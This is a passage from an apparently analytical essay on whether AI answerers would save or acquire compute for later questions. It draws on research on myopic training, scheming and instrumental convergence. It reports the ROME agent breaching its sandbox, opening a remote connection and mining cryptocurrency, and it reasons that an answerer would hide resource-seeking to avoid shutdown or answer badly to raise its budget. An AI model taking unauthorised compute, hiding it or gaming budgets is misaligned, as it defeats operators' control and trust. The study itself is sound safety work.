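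| Discount factor γ | Safe plan | Exploratory plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

Exploring is better when γ is above about 0.48. Below that, the agent should be greedy even though it gets some credit for later attempts. Credit for later outputs therefore justifies investing in them only if it is large enough to outweigh the immediate loss.

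LaMer had higher success rates than ordinary reinforcement learning, by 11 percentage points on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 14 on MineSweeper and 19 on WebShop. Both methods used the same number of attempts per model update, so the difference didn't simply come from more practice. LaMer's play was also more varied on MineSweeper, as we'd expect from an agent that had learned to explore.

This is the closest match to the hypothesis in a language model that acts for itself, but some of the gain may not come from the credit for later attempts. LaMer's agents also practised using their own reflections and earlier attempts, while ordinary training treated every attempt as a fresh start. Each later attempt is also at the same task, so what the agent learns on the first is almost certain to be relevant. An answerer facing a stream of unknown questions has much less reason to explore in preparation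 for them.

LaMer's agents can carry only information from one attempt to the next, because the environment resets each time. The other systems were similarly limited. GPT-2 could pass on internal states but used a fixed amount of computation on each token, and the memory writers could only edit a store of text. These models learned to invest in information and intermediate results, but had no way to invest in hardware. If the environment let an agent keep processors or unused compute budget between attempts, the same formula would give it credit for those too.

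## Can an answerer trained on one question at a time still act for later ones?

Developers can train an answerer on one question at a time, giving its work on each question no credit for success on another. The answerer may still learn to give up accuracy on the current question for the sake of later ones. Some part of the training process may reward this without the developers noticing, or the model may develop a concern for later questions that nothing rewards. Experiments on very small systems have shown that hidden rewards can have this effect. The case that such concern can arise without reward still rests mostly on argument.

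### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

A news recommender can raise its accuracy at predicting clicks by learning more about its readers, or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learner will change its own future inputs to make its task easier. They call an incentive for a behaviour *hidden* if the behaviour would improve performance but the learner wouldn't learn it even with unlimited capacity and training.

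One of their tests is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Here the agent plays each round against its own previous action, which it can't see. The table gives its reward.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
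| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the present round's reward by 1/2 and raises the next round's by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the learning rule counted only the present reward. A myopic learner should defect, and an agent fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

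Plain learners passed the test. The basic one used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that makes an action more or less likely depending on the reward that followed it. Having cooperated last round adds 1 to the present reward whichever action the agent takes now, so it favours neither action and its effect cancels out on average. That leaves only the reward lost by cooperating.

In a second test, which used supervised learning, a model predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction was zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one removed all the variation in the other at the next step. Doing so adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now and makes the next prediction easier, much like giving a slightly worse answer to simplify the next question. Plain gradient descent passed this test too.

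### How myopic learners came to cooperate

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop of selection that trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The learners often failed both tests, although their own updates were as myopic as before. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements.

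One explanation is that the outer loop selects over a longer span than the learners' own updates. It scores each agent by its reward in the last round of the interval, and an agent that consistently tends to cooperate earns more in that round because it also cooperated in the round before. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced the outer loop with one that maximised the total reward over the last T rounds. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than one.

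Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with intervals of a single round, so a longer span can't be the whole explanation. The other mechanism is that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so cooperation tends to be correlated with higher reward. In an example from the appendix, one of five cooperating agents starts to defect. It gets 1/2 in that round, more than the others, so the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. But an agent that keeps defecting gets −1/2 in each later round while the cooperators get 0, so the outer loop starts replacing defectors with copies of cooperators.

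Correlation can also fool a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Suppose the agent's last action matches its present one with probability m. Then

average reward for cooperating = m − 1, and average reward for defecting = 1/2 − m.

If the two actions are unrelated (m = 1/2), defecting looks better, at 0 against −1/2. If m is above 3/4, cooperating looks better.

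In three of five runs, a Q-learner with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Its estimates for the two actions both stayed around −0.07. Whenever the estimate for defecting became the higher one, the agent defected several times in a row, got −1/2 in most of those rounds, and went back to cooperating. An estimate of −0.07 for both actions implies that 7% of its cooperative moves and 57% of its defections came straight after a defection. The agent would then cooperate about 86% of the time, which fits what Krueger and colleagues observed.

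This result is fragile. The agent always learned to defect unless Krueger and colleagues gave it an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Even then, only 10 of 30 runs (including the three above) ended in cooperation, though cooperation persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

The Q-learner also had no objective that counted future rewards. It credited its present action with the benefits of its previous one. An answerer could similarly acquire a habit of saving computation for later questions, even though its objective doesn't count them.

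### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*, which trains several learners in parallel and rotates them through separate copies of the environment. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner occupies that copy next, so cooperating no longer improves the first learner's relative score.

In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in plain learners. The main exception was the setup with only ten learners and one-round intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, none of the Q-learners ended up mostly cooperating.

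Context swapping didn't work in a simulation of news recommendation. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers came back more often if they liked what they saw. Recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner, but they also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes, and it slowed learning in recommenders without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think the method suits this setting poorly because the simulated audiences become less alike, so a recommender needs to treat each one differently. An answerer moved between users who ask about different things could have the same difficulty.

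### The same game with saved compute

These experiments are about reward, and the agents had no compute to spend or store, but the game is easy to restate with saving compute as the cooperative act. Suppose each question comes with an allowance of compute, and the answerer can either spend it all or save four units. The operator doubles whatever the answerer saves, so the next question gets eight extra units. The table gives invented probabilities of a right answer.

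| | Spends everything now | Saves four units now |
|---|---|---|
| Spent everything on the previous question | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Saved four units on the previous question | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Saving lowers accuracy on the current question by five percentage points and raises it on the next question by ten. An answerer that always saves is right 75% of the time, and one that always spends is right 70% of the time. These payoffs are the same as Krueger and colleagues', apart from the scale.

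If their results apply here, policy-gradient training that scores each question separately should teach the answerer to use all its available computation on each one. But developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. If they compare accuracy on late questions in a stream where unused computation carries over, they will tend to keep a version that saves computation.

The Q-learner's mistake should be easier to avoid here, because an answerer can usually see its balance. Spending gives five points more in each row of the table, so a learner that estimates the rows separately will find that spending is better. Selection between versions would still favour savers even if the balance were shown, because versions that saved earlier would have larger balances and better scores.

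### Two meanings of "episode"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws on these experiments in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. He distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. The *intuitive episode* is the natural-looking unit that designers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimize. If a training run lasts six months, the incentivized episode can't be longer than that, because no update could have responded to anything later, and it is usually much shorter.

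Carlsmith's example is an agent that can each day either take 1 point of reward or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The designers call a day an episode. Agents that give earn more over the whole run, but on Carlsmith's understanding, which he calls hazy, some common training algorithms need not favour giving. With those algorithms, the day can remain the incentivized episode even if the agent could earn more later by giving, and presumably even if it knows this.

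Outer loops of selection can lengthen the incentivized episode, though Carlsmith notes that they may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. He recommends looking closely at how a particular training process works and running experiments, instead of assuming that the unit the designers chose is the incentivized episode.

### When a memory lengthens the episode

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one, so an episode need not match a transcript. If developers train a model to check its own work and reward the checking separately, the work and the checking are two episodes, even when they appear in the same transcript. Several transcripts belong to one episode if a single reward depends on work from all of them.

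On this definition, persistent memory doesn't lengthen the incentivized episode by itself. Suppose that writing a note during question 1 lowers the expected score r₁ by 0.02 and raises the score on question 2, r₂, by 0.10. If training credits the work on question 1 with r₁ alone, it discourages the note. If it credits that work with r₁ + wr₂, the note changes the total by

−0.02 + 0.10w,

which is positive when w is above 0.2.

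So the reward on question 2 has to update the policy that wrote the note in a way that reinforces writing it. Even if the same network answers both questions and learns from r₂, the update may still reinforce only what the network did on question 2. The table applies this condition to several ways of using memory.

| Arrangement | Does the score on a later question reinforce writing the note? |
|---|---|
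| Developers add the memory after training ends | No |
| Memory carries over during training, but each score credits only the work on its own question | No |
| One score covers a series of questions with a shared memory | Yes, up to the end of the series |
| A separate model writes the notes and gets the later score | Yes for the writer, no for the answerer |
| Developers keep the version that does best over a stream with memory | Indirectly, through selection between versions |

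Later consequences can also affect the score for the present question. Farquhar and colleagues train a model on each step alone, but let an overseer add approval for steps that look useful for the future. They warn that this approval mustn't depend on what actually happened next. When it did, multi-step cheating could return despite the myopic training. Likewise, if a grader scores today's answer only after seeing whether a note helped with tomorrow's questions, the incentivized episode includes those questions too.

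### Goals without a time limit

Even if the incentivized episode is a single question, the model may learn a goal that extends beyond it. Carlsmith argues that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and may still care about it after the time is up. An answerer could similarly learn to aim for correct answers in general, instead of a correct answer to the present question.

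Carlsmith adds that a model may measure time in tokens or simulated steps, while the incentivized episode is a stretch of calendar time. A model that has learned to finish a task within 100 clicks hasn't necessarily learned to ignore what happens next week. A model may also misjudge where an episode ends. Redwood Research considers AIs that seek reward on the current episode but think of their whole deployment as one episode. An answerer like that would have reason to prepare for later questions even though it cared only about the current episode.

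The main reply is that gradient descent penalizes any sacrifice of present reward. Carlsmith imagines the maths model spending its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. The letter might be the best way to get the problem solved eventually, but it would get a low score, and training would push the model to stop writing such letters.

In the comments on Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), Evan Hubinger and others debated how widely this reply applies. One commenter, Ofer, had proposed a learning algorithm that leaves a model unchanged if it succeeds in an episode and randomizes all its parameters if it fails. After a very long time, the remaining model will probably be one whose behaviour leads to success in every later episode. Dai objected that gradient descent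 works differently, because the gradient from the present episode moves the model away from parameters that increase the present loss to reduce future losses. Ofer agreed that the argument didn't apply to gradient descent but thought it might still apply to evolutionary algorithms.

Hubinger thought that gradient descent could produce far-sighted models anyway, because they might be simpler or easier to find. Dai doubted this, arguing that a model probably has parameters that control how far ahead it looks, and that gradient descent would adjust them until the model was fully myopic. Hubinger answered that reinforcement learning discounts rewards from step to step within an episode but has no discount factor between episodes. He expected a model whose actions can affect later episodes to keep discounting in the same way across the boundary. Paul Christiano, another participant, said that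 most algorithms in use roughly converge to optimizing reward per episode. His claim concerns what training optimizes, which may differ from the trained model's own goal.

Dai's argument holds only if looking ahead lowers the answerer's score during training. If unused compute disappears after every training question, a far-sighted answerer that understands this will use all of it, just as a myopic one would. If unused compute carries over during training but each question still gets credit only for its own score, the far-sighted answerer will save some, do slightly worse on the present question, and be penalized. Letting compute carry over in training may therefore help remove the answerer's concern for later questions, as long as the decision to save gets no credit for later scores.

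The penalty may also be small. In the earlier two-day example, the last 60 units added five percentage points, so saving ten of them would lower the score by about 0.8 points or less. Someone comparing a saver with a spender would need roughly 11,000 questions from each to distinguish a 0.8-point difference from chance. Gradient descent adds up small effects over a long run, so it might still remove the habit of saving, but other pressures could easily outweigh such a small penalty. Writing unrequested notes incurs no penalty if it doesn't lower the present score.

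Carlsmith suggests *adversarial training*, which would create situations meant to expose a longer-term goal. Developers could offer a model a few gold coins now or more coins after the episode, and train against choosing the later coins. He is fairly optimistic about this for models that don't yet understand that they are in training. A model that does understand might take the coins now to hide its goal. OpenAI similarly distinguishes models that value a grader's approval for itself from models that seek it to protect another objective, for instance by avoiding modification. If a far-sighted model behaves perfectly in training for that reason, it gives up no reward during training, so gradient descent has nothing to penalize.

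Training might even create such a goal because having one improves scores, but Carlsmith has doubts about this route. Gradient descent finds only improvements it can reach through tiny changes, and slightly extending a model's time horizon may not be enough to make it start protecting its goals.

### Uncertainty about position, and reasoning about copies

A model could also act for later questions while optimizing only for the present one. In Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger's *Open Problems with Myopia*, an agent can press a button for +1 reward, but pressing it gives −10 to every agent after time step 1,000. If the agent doesn't know which step it is on and assigns probability p to being past step 1,000, its expected reward for pressing is 1 − 10p, so it should refrain if p is above 10%.

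Another of their examples has two selfish players, Alice and Bob. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Now suppose the game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions. If only one tries to defect, each gets 0.5 on average. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, by 0.5 if the other cooperates and by 1.5 if the other defects.

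These examples don't apply directly to saved compute, because savings help only later questions. An answerer that can't tell whether it is on question 5 or question 1,500 gains five points by spending all its compute either way. This uncertainty gives it no reason to save unless it also treats its choice as evidence about what it did on earlier questions.

Xu and Hubinger also describe this kind of reasoning, which they call *superrationality*. The same model answered the previous question, so if it decides to save now, it probably decided to save then. Suppose it can't see its balance and assigns probability m to its choices on the two questions matching. In the saved-compute game, it can expect 0.65 + 0.10m from saving and 0.80 − 0.10m from spending. Saving looks better when m is above 3/4, the same threshold at which the Q-learner's estimates favour cooperation, though the Q-learner's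 estimates come from averaging past rewards rather than from argument. An answerer that knew it was on the first question would have no earlier choice to benefit from, so uncertainty about its position can matter when combined with this reasoning.

Some current language models reason like this when a prompt raises the subject. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against another AI. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave the two players' similarity as a percentage, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, and it stopped cooperating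 at higher levels of similarity.

In their written reasoning, the models usually cited their own payoff, and they made superrational arguments more often as similarity rose. But the other player was a separate AI, not an earlier run of the same model, and the similarity score came from the prompt. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise. The experiment shows that models can follow the argument, but not that they would think of it while answering ordinary questions, or act on it if that made their answers worse.

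The reply about gradient descent also applies here. Training that scores each question alone will discourage a model from saving if saving makes it less accurate, whatever reasoning led it to save. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expects policy-gradient training to teach reward-seeking agents to defect in such games if the training includes similar enough games. This leaves open what a model will do if it first faces the choice after training.

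In the discussion with Dai, Ofer suggested a stranger way for a model that cares only about the present question to have wider effects. It might cause many copies of itself to run under conditions that guarantee a good score, so that it would probably be one of those copies. Christiano replied that if a model did this during training, it would be penalized.

### What tests on language models add

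No published study seems to have tested a language model in a version of Krueger and colleagues' game where the cooperative act is saving compute or notes. The closest experiments vary how far credit assignment extends within a single task.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) compares the behaviour of transformers trained from rewards alone with several known decision rules. When each step was rewarded on its own, the closest match was a rule labelled KG, probably the knowledge gradient, which looks one step ahead. When the final outcome was rewarded, the closest match was Bayes DP, which plans ahead by dynamic programming. The researchers also varied the discount factor, which sets how much credit an action gets for later progress, and the closest match switched between the two rules at a value between 0.5 and 0.7. This supports the view that models tend to look about as far ahead as their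 training rewards them for looking. The experiment doesn't test whether models stop looking ahead at the end of an episode when their actions could affect the next one.

Farquhar and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Besides their tests with language models, they trained simpler agents in a grid world, where an agent could block a camera and then score twice when it should have scored only once. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agents to do this, but training on each step alone didn't. The researchers also proved that an agent trained with their method has an incentive to control the present state and reward but none to control later ones.

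The proof is about incentives, but Farquhar and colleagues say that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may do things that its reinforcement learning never directly encouraged. Many developers want their answerers to behave like helpful assistants, and a helpful human assistant would put something aside for tomorrow's questions. A model that learned to imitate one might do the same, even if its training scored each question separately.

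## When does saving computation become a reason to secure more of it?

Unlike saving compute, securing more of it changes the limits that somebody else set. But an extra unit of compute tomorrow is equally useful whether the answerer saved it today or obtained it elsewhere. So an answerer with a reason to save compute will often have some reason to secure more, and whether it acts on that reason depends mostly on what it would have to give up or risk.

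### What can be stockpiled

Processor time can't be stored. Horvitz remarked in 2001 that most of the world's computational resources were going unused as he wrote, and none of that idle time can be recovered. An answerer can stockpile only the results of past computation or claims on future computation.

| What is left after a question | Can a later question use it? | What can make it worthless |
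|---|---|---|
| Idle processor time | No | It disappears at once |
| Unspent compute credits | Yes, if the operator lets them carry over | An expiry date, or a cut in the budget |
| Stored results | Yes, if the later question is related | Changes in the facts, or deletion |
| Access to machines | Yes, for any question | The owner withdraws it |

Designers can choose which of a model's resources last. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which a durable log records everything that happens in a session, so the model can go back to its past work. Passwords and access tokens for outside services stay where the model's code can't reach them. The container in which the model runs code is disposable, and the system can start a new one if it fails, so the model has no lasting machine of its own.

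Horvitz's theory suggests that the harder a stream of questions is to predict, the more an answerer that cares about later questions should prefer general-purpose computation to stored results. Horvitz lets a system add an "unknown" problem to its forecast, to stand for all the questions it hasn't thought of. The system can't work on this problem in advance, because it doesn't know what to compute, but it could still keep credits or machines in reserve, since those are useful for any question.

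### What one more unit is worth

Let V(B) be the expected number of right answers to later questions if the answerer has B units for them and divides those units as well as possible. The slope of V is the value of one more unit, which is the price of compute λ again. If the answerer gives later questions a weight of w, securing Δ extra units is worthwhile when

w × [V(B + Δ) − V(B)] > the cost of getting them,

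where the cost includes any accuracy it gives up on the current question. For an answerer that is myopic per question, w is zero and so is the left side.

In the two-day example, spending 12 units on one of tomorrow's ten questions raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 80%. Each unit therefore adds about 0.017 expected right answers until tomorrow's supply reaches 120 units, and nothing after that. An answerer that saves 60 units today can still use 60 more.

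Now suppose the operator makes unused units expire overnight. The answerer can't save anything, so all 120 units are worth securing. It also has 60 units today that would add only 0.05 to its chance of a right answer. If it spent them trying to get more for tomorrow, getting just 12 units would be worth 0.20. An expiry rule stops an answerer from saving but gives it more reason to secure compute if it cares about tomorrow.

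Idle time works the same way if the answerer can influence how much it gets. In the earlier example with three possible problems, 10 seconds of preparation left an expected wait of 2.0 seconds. If the answerer wrote a longer reply that took its user another 5 seconds to read, it could finish the second problem and start on the third, cutting the expected wait to 0.6 seconds. An answerer built only to minimise waiting over the whole stream would therefore have an incentive to pad its answers.

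The general principle is simple. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares a set of policies Π₁ with a larger set Π₂ that contains all of them, and concludes that

best expected value in Π₂ ≥ best expected value in Π₁.

Extra options can't make the best available plan worse if they are free and leave the old options unchanged, which is why more compute is rarely bad to have. But they may not make the plan better either, and a trained system may not use them well. Acquiring resources in practice also takes time and can provoke responses that reduce their value. It therefore doesn't follow that an answerer should seek more compute.

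### When the investment pays

Suppose an answerer can give up accuracy L on the current question to gain g on every later one. It might spend most of its allowance on a request for a faster machine, for instance, and answer the current question with what is left. If it discounts each later question by a further factor γ, the investment is worth

−L + gγ + gγ² + gγ³ + … = −L + gγ/(1 − γ).

It is worthwhile only if L is below gγ/(1 − γ), or equivalently, if γ is above L/(L + g). With L = 0.20 and g = 0.01, the threshold for γ is 0.20/0.21, or about 0.952.

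| Discount factor γ | Value of gaining 0.01 on every later question | Worth giving up 0.20 now? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | No |
| 0.96 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Yes |

When γ is zero, the answerer considers only the current question, so the investment is never worthwhile, however large g is. Without discounting (γ = 1), it is worthwhile if more than 20 questions remain.

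Current training methods that give credit across outputs are mostly far from this threshold. LaMer, with up to three attempts per task and a discount factor of 0.6, credits the first attempt with at most 0.96 times g. For a gain of 0.01, that justifies giving up less than one percentage point now. The version of MemCon that passed credit back over five tasks, with a discount factor of 0.8, would justify giving up less than three. Training like this can teach a system to write useful notes, which take little away from the current task. It does much less to encourage large sacrifices now for small, distant returns.

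An answerer that counts every question it will ever get has more reason to secure computation. Over 10,000 questions without discounting, a gain of 0.00002 per question would be enough to justify losing 0.20 now. A popular service might get that many questions in a few minutes. If a model acquired a goal without a time limit, as Carlsmith thinks possible, even a tiny hardware improvement could look worth a bad answer.

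### What weakens the incentive

The rule assumes that g never changes and that the answerer will still be there to collect it. With a discount factor of 0.98, a gain of 0.01 on every later question is worth 0.49, well above the 0.20 given up to get it.

Returns usually fall as an answerer gets more compute. If a second machine adds only half as much as the first, it is worth about 0.25, which covers its cost. A third that adds a quarter as much as the first is worth 0.12, less than it costs, so the answerer should stop at two. In the two-day example, returns fall to zero once more compute would not improve the answers to tomorrow's ten questions. They fall more slowly if the stream contains questions that always benefit from more work, such as open problems in mathematics.

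The answerer's investment can also lose value as machines age and stored results go out of date. If the gain shrinks by 5% with each question, the investment is worth only 0.14.

The answerer may also get fewer questions than expected. If there is a 3% chance after each question that the operator will retire it for unrelated reasons, the effective discount factor falls from 0.98 to about 0.951. The value of the investment then falls from 0.49 to about 0.19, just too little to make it worthwhile.

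An attempt to secure compute can itself get the answerer shut down. Suppose it has 100 questions left, answers 80% of them correctly, and could raise that to 81%. Let s be the chance that the operator notices the attempt and stops the answerer for good. If it leaves things alone, it can expect 80 right answers. If it makes the attempt, it can expect

81 × (1 − s) − 0.20.

The attempt is worthwhile only if s, the chance of being stopped, is below about 1%. An answerer that cares a lot about later questions also has a lot to lose, so even a small risk of being stopped can outweigh a modest improvement. But it also has a reason to hide the attempt, because hiding it lowers s. The calculation assumes that the answerer values only its own right answers. If it would be just as happy for a replacement to answer the remaining questions correctly, it would lose much less by being stopped.

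A fixed budget removes the incentive to secure more compute only if the answerer's actions can't affect the budget. If an operator raises the budget whenever accuracy drops, the answerer can get more compute by answering badly.

The answerer also needs a way to act. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that an algorithm's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers defined. A chess program searches over chess moves, so no amount of computing power would lead it to look for ways of winning outside the game. This seems right for a chess program, and for a theorem prover whose only moves are steps in a proof. The argument is much less reassuring for a language model that can run programs and send messages, because its search space includes a great many ways of getting processors. Even an answerer that can only write text could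 ask for more processors.

### The argument that most goals call for resources

The best-known argument for resource-seeking also starts with chess. Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care, because systems with goals tend towards certain "drives", including one to acquire resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) restates the argument: the robot needs computation to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it will develop subgoals of getting both, which could lead it to break into computers or rob banks. It will also prefer to get resources early, since it can then use them for longer. This preference matches the investment rule, in which an improvement is worth more when more questions remain.

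The two chess examples conflict less than they seem to, because Omohundro's robot can buy things and use other computers, while the program in the 2018 essay can only move pieces.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) made the argument more precise with a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions, each with a state that can change. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region, and its resources determine which actions are available. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it picks the feasible strategy with the highest total.

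The agent is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility. A *cheap lunch* is a plan within one region that may need resources to start but returns them all and produces extra. For example, solar panels eventually return the energy used to make them. Their first lemma covers an agent that is indifferent to a region and isn't gathering any resources there. If the agent can carry out a cheap lunch there using only spare resources, doing so leaves it at least as well off, and better off if its best possible strategy needs the extra resources. They conclude that the agent will take such resources unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to.

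We can apply this to an answerer by treating each question as a region whose value depends on the answer, and somebody else's processors as one more region. If the answerer assigns that region the same value no matter who uses the processors, it can take them without lowering its total, and the extra computation may help it do better on a later question.

This argument depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the agent values the final state of a whole history, so in this application its objective already spans multiple questions. If an answerer cares only about the current question, its history ends there, and processors that would yield a net benefit only later have no value to it. The second is that the answerer is indifferent to the region containing the processors, which would not be true of one that had learned to avoid using machines without permission.

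An AI that cares only about its current question can still have a reason to secure more compute. Benson-Tilsen and Soares repeat Marvin Minsky's speculation that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the whole Earth into supercomputers. If a question is hard enough and has no deadline, securing more compute can be worth the effort for that question alone. Later questions add to the incentive, and they probably provide nearly all of it when questions are easy and have short deadlines.

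### Having resources and going after them

Critics of this argument distinguish the claim that resources would help with many different goals from the claim that agents with those goals will pursue resources. Supporters tend to conflate the two. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad separates them in Nick Bostrom's well-known statement of the thesis, where Bostrom infers the second from the first.

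Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence* why something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether pursuing something is rational depends on what the pursuit requires, how likely it is to succeed, and what else the agent could do. The same is true under the investment rule, since L can easily exceed the value of everything that follows.

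In one of his examples, an AI wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, which makes it almost exactly like a myopic answerer. Hoarding resources would be irrational because it would only delay the milk. Similarly, an answerer that cares about one easy question gains nothing from a detour to find more processors.

Gallow also considers an agent whose desires we know nothing about, treating them as a random sample from all possible desires. In any one-off choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. Over a sequence of choices, he finds a bias towards keeping options open, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. Suppose the agent is offered a different prize each day for ten days and can take only one. If its desires are random, the chance that it likes the first prize best is one in ten, so it will probably wait.

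The waiting game is a little like saving compute, because an answerer can still use a saved unit on any later question. But random desires are a poor model of an answerer. Its designers trained it to give right answers, and Gallow accepts that training an AI for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task. If we know that an answerer wants to be right as often as possible over a long stream of questions, and that computation makes it right more often, then its desires aren't random with respect to computation. Gallow's results about random desires then apply much less to the answerer, though his point about costs still applies in full.

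He also points out that models like Benson-Tilsen and Soares's usually describe outcomes without recording how the agent brought them about, which real agents can care about. An AI that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to acquire anything. Similarly, an answerer might prefer devising a better method to obtaining units of computation that nobody granted it, even when both lead to the same number of right answers.

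*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some support for the idea that agents will seek all-purpose resources such as money, energy and compute, insofar as these help them achieve any end they set themselves. For a broader notion of power that doesn't depend on the agent's goals, the paper proves only a weak version of the claim and shows that the stricter versions are false.

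*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that most people sometimes pursue money, so showing that an agent will pursue some resources falls far short of showing that it will pursue them to a catastrophic degree. The answerer in the two-day example has no use for more than 60 additional units. An answerer with that objective might well ask its operator for them. To pursue the supercomputers in Minsky's example, it would need a very long stream of questions or a very hard question, as well as the means to act and little risk of being stopped.

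### Does an answerer have to think about itself?

An answerer would decide to secure compute only if it recognised that it runs on processors, that more of them would improve its answers, and that it could do something other than answer. It isn't obvious why a system that only works on the question it has been given would reason like that. It might know what an oracle is without applying that knowledge to itself.

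The opposite view is that a very capable answerer needs some model of itself to answer hard questions. It has to learn as it works, so it must keep track of what it knows and what it doesn't. Identifying what information it lacks is close to working out what it could do with more computing power, and it may be hard to train an answerer to do one without the other.

The second view is stronger for answerers that manage their own compute. An answerer that is penalised for each unit of compute it uses has to estimate how much another unit would improve its answer. Its designers deliberately built it to make that estimate, which is most of what it needs to recognise that a larger allowance would help. They could avoid this by leaving the estimate to a separate allocator, as Zhai and colleagues did with their classifier. But an answerer can recognise a limit without planning to change it, just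 as plenty of software checks how much memory is free and never tries to get more.

Two reported cases illustrate how far current language models have gone in securing computation and in saving it. In one, an agent used processors that nobody had given it for that purpose. In the other, a model stopped work early because it estimated that it was running out of room.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

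*ROME* is an open-source language-model agent for programming and similar tasks. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, letting it run tools and code inside sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain its actions. *Let It Flow* (2025), their report, describes a burst of severe alerts from Alibaba Cloud's firewall about the training servers. Something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

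The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the firewall's records with their own logs and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. According to the logs, the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic. In the most striking case, it opened a remote-access connection from the training system to an outside machine. It also used graphics processors assigned to the training run to mine cryptocurrency. The task prompts included no instructions to do any of this, and the tasks didn't require it.

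This is a clear case of an AI agent taking compute for a purpose nobody had authorised, but much weaker evidence of an agent securing compute for later questions. Mining uses up processor time to earn money, and the report notes that it diverted computation from training. To benefit from it on later tasks, the agent would have had to keep the proceeds, find them again in a new sandbox, and spend them on processors, and the report doesn't describe it doing any of these.

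The agent also had no obvious reward incentive to try. The training system scores each *trajectory*, the record of one attempt at a task, and updates the model from those scores. Money from mining couldn't have raised the agent's reward on a later task unless something else carried credit between tasks. The agent could still have been mining to help with later tasks if it had developed a goal that training didn't reward, but nothing in the team's account of the incident suggests that.

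The developers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" implies that mining served some further goal, but they don't identify one or quote any of the agent's reasoning at the time. A simpler explanation is that the agent was trying out varied actions, which reinforcement learning depends on. A model that has read a large amount of code from the internet has very likely read mining software too. If a run that included mining also completed its task, the reward would have reinforced the mining along with everything else the agent did in that run. Alternatively, something in the files of certain tasks may have led the agent to mining. The matching timestamps show that the agent's actions caused the traffic, but not why it took them.

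Mining showed no pattern over time, which is slight evidence that it was not a learned strategy. If it had somehow benefited the agent, it should have become more common as training went on.

The incident is better evidence of what the agent could do than of why it did it. The developers had designed their sandboxes to isolate each task and restrict its network access, but the agent still reached the network and the processors. An operator who relies on an answerer being unable to act needs to check what the answerer's tools can reach.

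In response to cases like this, the developers planted temptations and malicious instructions in ordinary tasks, then trained the model on examples of completing those tasks safely.

### Models that stop too early

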